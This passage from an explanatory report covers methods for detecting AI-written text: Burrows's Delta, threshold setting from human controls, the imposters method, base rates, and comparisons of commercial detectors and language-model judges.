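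Geng and Poibeau use a narrower definition when they discuss how to evaluate detectors, counting only content that models produce through normal prompts. They argue that detectors in practice look for only part of what models can write, probably the part that the most common and direct prompts produce. To illustrate the problem, they had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. They scored the results with Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is. In one of its two settings, it gave Turing's original a 33 per cent chance of being machine-generated and the 20 AI versions chances of 19 to 79 per cent, with ten of them scoring below the original.

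Definitions can also differ on how much AI editing makes a text AI writing. Desai and colleagues point out that any human text edited by a model counts as AI prose in their test collections, even though the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A lightly edited essay can therefore be AI prose under one definition and human under the other, even when people agree on how it was edited.

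*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) separates a text's content from its wording. A person may supply both, a model may supply both, a model may reword a person's content, or a model's content may appear in more human-sounding words. Conferences often accept papers that a model has polished but reject ones it has made up, while a writing teacher may forbid both. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes four levels of AI involvement: none, surface corrections, reorganisation of a person's material, and writing from little more than a topic. The paper stresses that involvement is a fact about how someone produced the text, and that a detector's score does not directly reveal it.

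The best evidence on separating words from ideas comes from *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026). When models wrote documents from detailed human outlines, Pangram flagged 92 per cent as AI. In another experiment, 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories, and Pangram flagged only 8 per cent. The paper's own detector, also called IdeaLens, reduces a document to an outline before judging it. It flagged 7 per cent of the documents with human ideas and 68 per cent of the stories with AI ideas.

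A distance based on common words should behave much like Pangram, a trained detector, because both respond to wording. An essay that a student plans carefully and has a chatbot write will therefore probably match the AI set, while one that a student writes alone from a chatbot's plan will probably match the human set.

| Meaning of "AI-written" | Could a style distance measure it? |
|---|---|
| A machine produced, modified or extended the text | Only if the machine changed enough of the wording |
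| A language model produced the text | Often, but not if the model kept most of a person's wording |
| A model produced cohesive, grammatical and relevant text | As above, but the distance can't judge relevance |
| A model produced the text through normal prompts | Best of these four, if the AI set comes from similar prompts |
| A model chose the words | Perhaps, if the text is long enough |
| A model had the ideas | No, except where the ideas happen to affect the common words |

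In August 2026, Pangram flagged an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. Rajendhran and colleagues recount that he replied "Of course I used AI", and that the newspaper's editorial page editor defended the piece because the argument was Druckenmiller's own. The detector was apparently right about the wording, but that did not settle whose argument it was. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) similarly concludes that whether a model's paraphrase changes a text's authorship depends on the purpose. The original writer remains the author if the ideas are what matter, while AI detection is about the source of the style.

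Even if only the wording matters, a single distance can't show how a person and a model divided the work. If a writer uses "not" 0.8 times per 100 words and a model uses it 0.4 times, a text whose first half is the writer's and second half the model's will average 0.6, and so may a text that the model lightly edited throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how heavily each part of a text was edited, in order to tell such cases apart. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) trains a system to estimate how much of a text came from the person's prompt and to mark the words the person supplied. An investigator using Delta could compare the parts of a long text separately, but the word frequencies would be less reliable because each part would be shorter.

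## How should a match be tested before it is believed?

Human-written reports, recent prose and second-language writing can all closely resemble known AI writing. A match therefore means little until the investigator knows how often the same comparison labels texts certainly written by people as AI. To measure this, the investigator needs human texts, called controls, that are similar to the questioned text in genre, date and length.

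### Setting a threshold from human texts

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the word list, the distance formula and both reference sets, and keep them fixed from then on.
2. Score each control by its distance to the human set minus its distance to the AI set, so that a higher score points to AI.
3. Decide what false-positive rate is tolerable, and set the threshold so that no more than that share of the controls exceeds it.
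4. Score a second batch of controls and some known AI texts, and report how often the threshold flags each kind.
5. Score the questioned text.

Investigators should fix the settings before testing a text, because one who tries ten word lists and reports the one that gives "AI" will wrongly accuse people more often than the measured false positive rate.

For the third step, *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives an exact rule. With the m control scores sorted from lowest to highest, the rule flags any text that scores above the (m − k)th control, where k is m times the tolerable rate, rounded down. For 200 controls and a tolerable rate of 1 per cent, k is 2, so the threshold is the 198th score and at most two controls exceed it.

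Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, rank the questioned text among the controls instead:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the questioned text, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3 per cent. If a person wrote the text and it is the same kind of text as the controls, p will be 5 per cent or lower at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. But p can never fall below 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of controls. A teacher with 19 old essays as controls cannot get a p below 5 per cent, however much the questioned essay resembles AI writing.

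Even several hundred controls leave the false-positive rate uncertain. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), which tests detectors on Kazakh, calculates that when a threshold is set for 1 per cent on 391 human texts, the true rate is usually between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent. If the second batch has only 30 controls and the threshold flags none of them, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

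As with the French novels, the controls must not share authors with the human reference set, or the measured false-positive rate will be too low. *Authenticating the writings of Julius Caesar* (Kestemont, Stover and colleagues, 2016) divided its Latin test authors into two groups, using one to calibrate its methods and the other to test them. Fragments of the same long work should also be kept together. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of Romanian texts, assigns each whole work to either training or testing before cutting it into fragments.

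### What happens when the controls do not match

Janga and Zhan tested how a mismatch in length affects three detectors that score how predictable a text is. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5 per cent false-positive rate on 200-token passages, then applied it to 10-token passages. The rate rose to 29 per cent for Binoculars and fell to about 1 per cent for a simpler detector.

The rise has a general cause. If a score is an average over the words of a text, chance moves it further in a short text, which pushes more human texts over a fixed threshold:

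false-positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the length of the controls, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the value that gives the intended rate when n equals n₀. A threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent gives 5.0 per cent at half the length and 12.2 per cent at a quarter of it. The simpler detector's rate moved in the opposite direction because its average score for human text also changed with length. A difference between two Deltas is also noisier in short texts, though it is not exactly an average of this kind, so a threshold set on 2,000-word essays will probably flag too many 500-word ones.

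The share of human text wrongly flagged can also vary with genre and language. Janga and Zhan set one threshold for a mixture of encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, aiming to flag 5 per cent of 50-token human passages. The detector flagged 13.2 per cent of those from Wikipedia and 0.8 per cent of those from the news. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports that a threshold set to flag 5 per cent of human texts in English flagged 11.82 per cent of those in Spanish.

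The best controls often come from the same source as the questioned text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checks its detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does the same with web pages collected before 2022. Its detectors' thresholds had been set for a 1 per cent false positive rate on standard test collections, but the rate on these pages was higher. The false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because the detectors were responding to page templates.

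The simulation by Ren and colleagues suggests that error rates measured on older human-written control texts can be too low for current texts. If newer controls contain AI text, flagging it counts as a false positive, so the investigator sets the threshold too high and misses more AI writing.

Some texts are too short to judge. With its threshold set separately for each length to give a 5 per cent false-positive rate, Binoculars detected 59 per cent of 200-token AI passages but only 10.5 per cent of 10-token ones. At 10 tokens, it was only about twice as likely to flag an AI passage as a human one. Janga and Zhan propose giving no verdict at any length where the detection rate falls below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 80 per cent, they would have given no verdicts, since their longest passages had 200 tokens.

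### The General Imposters method

A threshold tests whether a match is unusual, while the General Imposters method tests whether it is stable. Koppel and Winter introduced the method in 2014 for authorship verification. It compares the questioned text with texts by a candidate author and with texts by distractors (the "imposters"), who are people known not to have written it. As Kestemont and colleagues describe it, a program does the following:

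1. It picks a random subset of the words or letter sequences.
2. It picks a random subset of the distractors.
3. It finds which of the remaining texts, the candidate's or a distractor's, is closest to the questioned text on those features alone.
4. It counts a win for the candidate if the closest text is the candidate's.
5. It repeats this many times and reports the share of rounds that the candidate won.

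The stylo package's version of the imposters method runs 100 rounds by default, each with half the words and half the distractors, according to R Documentation's *Authorship Verification Classifier Known as the Imposters Method*. If a match depends on a few words or on the absence of one strong rival, the candidate loses many rounds and gets a middling score.

Eder (2018), in *Authorship verification with the package stylo*, ran the method on stylo's Galbraith example. Rowling scored 1.00, Coben 0.34, and Lewis and Tolkien 0. To interpret such scores, Eder runs the method on texts of known authorship and finds the range of scores in which it is often wrong. That range was 0.43 to 0.55 for a collection of novels from the American South, but it differs for each collection, so it can't be used to interpret Coben's 0.34. The paper on Luke and Acts uses a hand-picked cutoff, accepting a candidate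 above 0.8, and suggests answering "I don't know" between 0.5 and 0.8.

Eder also recommends testing each author in the collection as the candidate, because the wrong authors should score close to zero. The detective novelist Macrae Burnet scored 0.69 in Orekhov's comparison, too high to pass this check.

For AI attribution, the investigator can treat AI as the candidate author and use texts by many people as distractors. Each round should include equal numbers of AI and human texts. With 100 AI texts and 50 human ones, the closest match would be an AI text in about two rounds in three, even if the questioned text were no closer to one kind than the other.

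The distractors also need to share the questioned text's genre. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, describe a test on chat logs in which the method was right 92 per cent of the time with other chat logs as distractors, 74 per cent with blogs, and 54 per cent, little better than guessing, with business emails or academic articles. They add that about 200 distractors from web searches can make up for a missing genre match. That remedy is riskier for AI attribution, because web pages collected today may be AI-written.

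AI texts can also be distractors. If a teacher wants to know whether a student wrote an essay, the student's earlier essays are the candidate's texts, and the distractors are classmates' essays and AI essays on the same subject. If the student's earlier essays win few rounds, wins for the AI essays would point to a model, while wins for classmates' essays would point to help from another person or a change in the student's style.

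A student might get round this by asking a chatbot to imitate the earlier essays. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite texts in the style of particular people, using their emails, text messages and tweets as examples. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, whichever of four prompting techniques was used. One of the six, a version of the imposters method that concentrates on the distractors most like the candidate, rejected slightly fewer imitations than genuine texts by other people, so some imitations did pass. Newer models may succeed more often.

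### Modelling only the AI texts

A comparison with human texts can fail when the human set contains nobody who writes like the questioned text's author. One-group detection tries to avoid this by modelling the AI texts as a compact group and treating anything far from it as human. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (*Human Texts Are Outliers*, 2025) argue that human writing is too varied for any sample to represent. A classifier trained to separate human from AI texts may therefore learn the human texts it has seen and fail on others.

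In one version of their system, a neural network turns each text x into a list of numbers, φ(x). The system finds the centre c of the N lists that come from AI texts, then trains the network to reduce their average squared distance from it:

(1/N) Σ |φ(x) − c|²

It labels a new text as AI if its distance from c is below a threshold, and as human otherwise.

To check that AI texts are more compact, Zeng and colleagues measured average distances in two collections. The clean collection contains ordinary human and AI texts, while the altered one includes texts changed by methods such as paraphrasing, swapping synonyms and adding misspellings.

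| Average distance | Clean text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Between AI texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Between human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Between AI and human texts | 1.60 | 0.79 |

The AI texts were closer together than the human texts in both the clean and the altered collections. In the altered collection, however, human texts were on average closer to AI texts (0.79) than to one another (0.87). An investigator who compared a typical human text's average distance to each set would therefore mislabel it as AI. A cutoff such as 0.5 on the distance to the AI texts alone would label typical texts of both kinds correctly. The clean and altered texts came from different collections, so the alterations may not explain the whole change.

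The groups can also overlap even when their averages differ. When Zeng and colleagues set the system to catch 95 per cent of AI texts, it mistook 8.9 per cent of human texts for AI in the clean collection and 38.3 per cent in the altered one.

These distances come from a trained neural network, so AI texts may not cluster as tightly when an investigator counts common words instead. The French retellings formed two clusters, so a single centre could fall between them. Measuring the distance to the nearest AI text would help with this problem, but not with AI-edited text, in which Shan and colleagues found no consistent footprint.

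Being far from the AI set doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since a text from an unfamiliar model, or any short text, may also be far from it. The investigator still needs human-written control texts to learn how many of them fall inside the cutoff.

### Why a distance is not a probability

A verdict such as "73 per cent likely to be AI" is easier to understand than a distance. The formula that *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* uses to produce such figures is called softmin. With only two candidates, AI and human, it reduces to:

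P(AI) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (Δ(human) − Δ(AI))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the text's distances to the AI and human sets. With c at 5, distances of 0.6 to AI and 0.8 to human give AI a probability of 73 per cent, and so do distances of 2.6 and 2.8. In the second case the text may not resemble anything in either set, but the probability does not reflect that.

With c at 20, the value that the paper uses, both pairs of distances would give 98 per cent.

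The paper's own results illustrate the problem. With 50 words and all the books included, the nearest text to Luke's Gospel was Matthew's, at a distance of 0.442 and a probability of 94.5 per cent. The two gospels share many nearly identical passages, which explains their closeness without a common author. When Matthew and Mark were removed, the nearest text was Acts. Its distance was larger, at 0.550, but its probability rose to 99.7 per cent because the strongest rivals had gone. Savoy, the paper's author, advises taking these probabilities "with a grain of salt", partly because the study uses so few texts.

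Zeng and Nini take the sounder approach of converting scores into likelihood ratios, using a formula fitted to cases with known answers. For AI attribution, the ratio would measure how many times more often a given result occurs with AI texts than with human ones. If a threshold flags 80 per cent of AI texts and 20 per cent of human texts, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. Texts far from both the AI and human sets would still need a separate cutoff.

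### How common AI writing is

To estimate the probability that a flagged text is AI-written, an investigator needs both a well-measured likelihood ratio and the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among all those being judged.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and the method is 80 per cent accurate on both AI and human essays. It flags 80 AI essays and 180 of the 900 human ones, so only 80 of the 260 flags, or 31 per cent, are right. If it still catches 80 per cent of the AI essays but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the human ones, it flags nine human essays, and 80 of 89 flags, or 90 per cent, are right.

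| Share of essays that are AI-written | Flags that are right, 20% false positives | Flags that are right, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 45% |
| 10% | 31% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 99% |

The last column assumes that the method still catches 80 per cent of AI essays, although a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer. If it caught 40 of the 100 AI essays, it would miss the other 60, and 40 of its 49 flags would be right.

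Uncertainty about the false-positive rate also makes the share of correct flags uncertain. With 391 controls, the true rate might lie between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent. If one essay in ten is AI-written and the method catches 80 per cent of those, between 77 and 96 per cent of flagged essays would be AI-written.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a similar example with a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both human and AI essays. Its flags are right about 16 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of essays are AI-written, and 95 per cent of the time if half are. Schnell also warns that a label such as "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled score, a percentile or the share of sentences that look like AI writing, rather than a probability. The p from a ranking among controls can be misread in the same way, because a p of 3 per cent does not mean there is a 3 per cent chance that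 a person wrote the text.

The base rate is usually unknown, so an investigator can report the result for several plausible rates, as in the table. A teacher who already suspects that AI wrote an essay may reasonably start from a higher rate. But if the suspicion came from the essay's formal, polished prose, the match may reflect the same features and should not count as separate evidence.

Checking many texts also raises the chance of a false match. If 30 students all wrote their own essays, a method with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent has about a 26 per cent chance of flagging at least one of them.

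### Errors that come from the collection

Controls show how a comparison performs with only one pair of reference sets, and different texts could have given a different answer. Eder and Rybicki, in *Do Birds of a Feather Really Flock Together*, tested this with novels in five languages. For each collection, they chose at random which books would represent each author, used Delta to attribute the rest, and repeated this 500 times. With 63 English novels by 17 authors, an unlucky choice could reduce accuracy to below 90 per cent, and results in the other languages were often less stable. They also cite a test in which Hoover deliberately chose an unfavourable set of reference novels, and Delta attributed only 16 of 25 books correctly.

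An investigator can test a match by redrawing the AI and human reference sets several hundred times from larger pools and reporting how often the verdict stays the same. This won't reveal a confound that runs through a whole pool, such as a human pool made up entirely of diaries.

The texts may also contain errors. In *Mind your corpus*, Eder imitated bad scans by replacing growing numbers of letters with random ones. With lists of up to 500 words, Delta sometimes still worked when 20 per cent of the letters were damaged, but with longer lists its accuracy fell quickly as the damage increased. When he added random noise to the word frequencies instead, the long lists were less affected than the short ones.

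This is less reassuring for AI attribution, because Eder damaged every text in a collection to a similar degree and did not test collections where only some texts are damaged. AI texts come straight from the model, while human texts may come from scans or old web pages. If the scanning software often misreads "the" as "tbe", the human profile will have too few uses of "the", and Delta will count the shortage as a difference in style.

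O'Sullivan objects to accusing students on the basis of stylometry alone, and his objection would stand even with clean texts, well-matched controls and a low false-positive rate. He argues that detection tools treat any departure from a supposed norm as suspicious, whether the norm is the student's earlier work or a collection of "authentic" student writing. Controls are such a collection, so the false-positive rate measured on them may not apply to a student who writes differently from the rest, for example because they are writing in a third language.

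*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* likewise calls for human review and evidence independent of the detector before anyone judges authorship or misconduct. Such evidence could include drafts, notes or a conversation about the essay. Schnell observes that a teacher can ask the student further questions, which a detector can't do with a finished text.

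## How does the method compare with trained detectors and with asking a language model?

Commercial detectors and chatbots can judge a suspicious text without the user having to collect reference sets and controls. A detector scores the text for a few cents, and a chatbot gives a verdict with reasons. Both now seem far more accurate on ordinary AI text than Burrows's Delta, which labelled just over 80 per cent of matched essays correctly. The size of the gap is uncertain because none of the studies below ran Delta as a detector on the same texts.

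### Commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human passages from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés. For every passage, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models each wrote a counterpart of similar content and length. With each detector's cutoff in the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, Originality.ai flagged 0.1 per cent and GPTZero 0.7 per cent. Pangram and GPTZero missed fewer than 3 per cent of any model's texts, while Originality.ai missed between 3 and 37 per cent, depending on the model.

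An open classifier trained on GPT-2's output, similar to the one in Uchendu and colleagues' study, flagged 95 per cent of the human passages as AI-written. Its scores for human and AI text were too similar for any cutoff to separate them well.

Since the detectors use different scales, Jabarian and Imas also compared them by setting a maximum false-positive rate and adjusting each detector's cutoff to meet it. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5 per cent without missing many more AI texts. They then ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten texts in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

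Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on a harder kind of AI text, imitations of particular writers. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before ChatGPT's release, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in that author's style. Each also wrote a piece on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words.

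| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces in which Gemini imitated an author. Some of the misses in the table were "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero return for texts that seem partly human. If those counted as detections, Pangram would have missed 6 per cent of all the imitations and GPTZero 9 per cent.

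The zero error rates for human text are uncertain. With no errors in 495 passages, the true rate could still be about 0.6 per cent, or higher, because five passages by one author are not five independent tests.

Delta might do better or worse on such imitations. GPT-3's imitations of novelists formed their own cluster, but those were pooled samples of several thousand words from a much older model.

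### Asking a language model

In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* was accused of publishing a story written by AI. Critics mocked the magazine for asking Claude whether this was true. The author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* asked only a few months too soon. Claude Opus 4.7, released that April, correctly identified who wrote 84 per cent of the 860 documents in their sample. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was right about 92 per cent.

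Recent language models detect AI text much better than older ones, which were close to useless. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts that the same models had written from matching prompts. Average accuracy was 52 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024, which labelled nearly everything human, and 94 per cent for models from 2026. Models released between those periods tended to label too many human texts as AI. Even among the 2026 models, accuracy fell as low as 73 per cent for some pairings of judge and writer. The models had no consistent advantage in recognising their own texts, so there is no particular reason to choose Claude over another model to check whether Claude wrote something.

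For their main test, Desai and colleagues gave each model one document at a time and a fixed prompt, with no web access, reference texts or candidate list. The prompt asked the model to identify, with quotations, the features that pointed to a person or an AI, and then to estimate how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from AI. The researchers counted prose as AI-written if the model estimated that at least half of it came from AI. They used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews.

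| System | Fully AI texts caught | Human ideas in AI prose caught | English human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | Not scored | 0.00% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Carbon flagged one as AI and Pangram none. Some of these public collections may have been in the models' training data, but that probably made little difference. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were at most 3.4 percentage points less accurate on 200 stories from after their training data ended than on the older fiction.

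Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the researchers free credits. The finding that general-purpose models match Pangram's detector does not favor the company, but that detector supplied the labels for one of the later tests.

The near-zero false-positive rates apply only to English. The researchers excluded 2,002 human documents from this calculation because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of the non-English ones. On all 11,689 human documents, Carbon was right 99.7 per cent of the time, which implies roughly 35 errors, only one of them on an English text. Carbon was partly right about the other flagged texts if they were machine-translated, but otherwise it is less reliable in other languages.

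Carbon's rate also rose on recent writing. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after all the models they tested had been released. Pangram labelled 812 of the articles human, and Carbon flagged 0.5 per cent of those, or about four. Other leading models flagged up to 5 per cent. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so the models may make more mistakes on current human prose, or they may have caught AI text that Pangram missed. The latter is plausible, since Pangram at first missed most of the GPT-5.4 abstracts in Ren and colleagues' test.

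The researchers also checked whether the models were relying on dates mentioned in the texts. They took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. For each of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Carbon, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas. Running the same prompt again on the original texts changed about as many. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much more affected by the new dates, and switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to AI.

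So the strong models didn't rely only on the stated date. But changing the year in a 1998 text to 2026 leaves its vocabulary and sentence structure the same, so the test can't show whether the models treat old-fashioned prose as human and modern prose as AI.

### Naming the company

Desai and colleagues also asked models which company's AI had written a text, again without a list of candidates. The texts were 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 companies, all written from the same prompts. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. For the other eight companies, Fable 5.2 did best, naming the right one for 35 per cent of the texts. Many of the wrong answers were Anthropic or OpenAI, as with Kimi K3, which the models usually took for Claude.

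This makes an answer of "Claude" or "GPT" much less reliable than one might expect from the 98 per cent. Fable 5.2 was right 51 per cent of the time when it named Anthropic and 39 per cent when it named OpenAI. The other eight companies made 21 of the 34 models but probably account for a much smaller share of the AI text most people come across, so both figures would be higher in everyday use.

These systems cannot yet reliably name the exact model that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the correct model for 64 per cent of texts by the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company, presumably because its training data contained little or no text by the new ones. An investigator using Delta could add samples from a new model on the day of its release.

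### Detectors have reference texts too

A detector's training examples can also be out of date or from the wrong genre. For instance, the detector that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged human sentences more often in later abstracts.

Tests of commercial detectors can easily miss this problem because the human texts in the tests are old too. Jabarian and Imas used only human passages from before 2020, and Epoch AI used passages from before ChatGPT. If a detector's training texts are from the same period, its low false-positive rate in these tests may not hold for people writing in 2026.

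Old texts can also make a test too easy. Half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages came from novels published before 2000, and some of these passages had no full stops. As a result, a readability formula based on sentence length gave the human novel passages an average school grade of 45, compared with 8 to 10 for the AI versions. Such passages look so unlike AI text that a detector could label them correctly even if it were not very good at recognising ordinary human prose.

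Genre also affects trained detectors. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages, 16 of which were fiction. It flagged 10 per cent of the human fiction but only about 1 per cent of the human blogs and scientific writing.

Error rates can also differ between political communities. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) tested several research detectors, including Binoculars, on political comments from YouTube and Reddit. It counted any flag on a comment posted before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, as a false positive, because people wrote practically everything posted before then. Most of the detectors had many false positives, and they flagged liberal comments more often than conservative ones. The detectors may have been responding to the comments' length or formality instead of the opinions in them,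 but liberal commenters would still face more false accusations. The audit did not include commercial detectors, which may behave differently.

Developers can reduce such errors by adding wrongly flagged human texts to the training examples. Dutta and colleagues did this with old social media posts and got a modest improvement. Pangram's developers do something similar and credit it for the detector's low false-positive rate.

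A language model's training data acts as its reference set. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31 per cent of good-quality web text from August 2026 was AI-generated. The training data of newer models therefore probably includes a great deal of AI writing, which may be one reason they recognise it so well. But nobody outside the company that trained a model can check which genres and years that writing came from, so outsiders can find a bias only by testing the model on human texts of the relevant kind.

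### What a simple distance still offers

Distances remain useful for studying groups of texts. Desai and colleagues used one to investigate why their language models attributed texts by Kimi K3 and some other models to Claude or GPT. The texts might have been similar, or the language models might have been defaulting to a familiar name. The researchers calculated Burrows's Delta between the models that wrote the texts, comparing their average z-scores on the same prompts for the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting.

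Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart, so a distance near 0.2 means two sets of texts are almost indistinguishable. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while the same companies' earlier models were at least 0.27 away. The closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more often the language models attributed its texts to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. So the resemblance was mostly real. Each model had written up to 25 texts per genre, so chance variation in single texts mattered much less than it would when judging one suspicious essay.

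An investigator can also see how much each word adds to a distance, which nobody can do with Pangram's score. This would have helped in the invented example of a human report that looked like AI writing. The report was far from the human stories on "I", "the" and "of", which all vary with genre, so the investigator could have suspected a poorly matched human set rather than an AI writer.

Language models give reasons for their verdicts, and these sometimes reveal a bad argument. In 9.5 per cent of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed that the text was older than language models. When it used the same argument on AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 per cent, so a user who sees that argument should discount the verdict. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. When Desai and colleagues compared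 Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, each pair agreed on at least 96 per cent of the verdicts about prose, but the factors they called decisive overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Delta doesn't depend on a vendor either. Anyone with the same texts and word list can reproduce the result years later, whereas developers can change a detector without notice and companies withdraw old models. The investigator also doesn't have to send the text to anyone, which can matter for anonymous writing because Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 per cent of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from the text alone.

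It named the authors of only 4 per cent of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and most students are at least as obscure. A teacher who wants to know whether an essay fits a student's earlier work still has to compare the two, for example with Delta.

Counting words for Delta costs practically nothing. At list prices, checking 1,000 essays of 500 words with Pangram 4.1 would cost about $250, and checking 1,000 documents of 750 words with GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27. But an investigator using Delta also has to collect matched human texts and generate AI ones, which for a single essay would cost far more than either service.

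For a single short text, Delta's advantages rarely make up for its lower accuracy. Pangram or a leading language model is the better choice, ideally after testing it on human-written texts of the same kind, such as essays from earlier classes.

Delta can be used to check a detector's result, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same difference in genre or date can cause errors in both.
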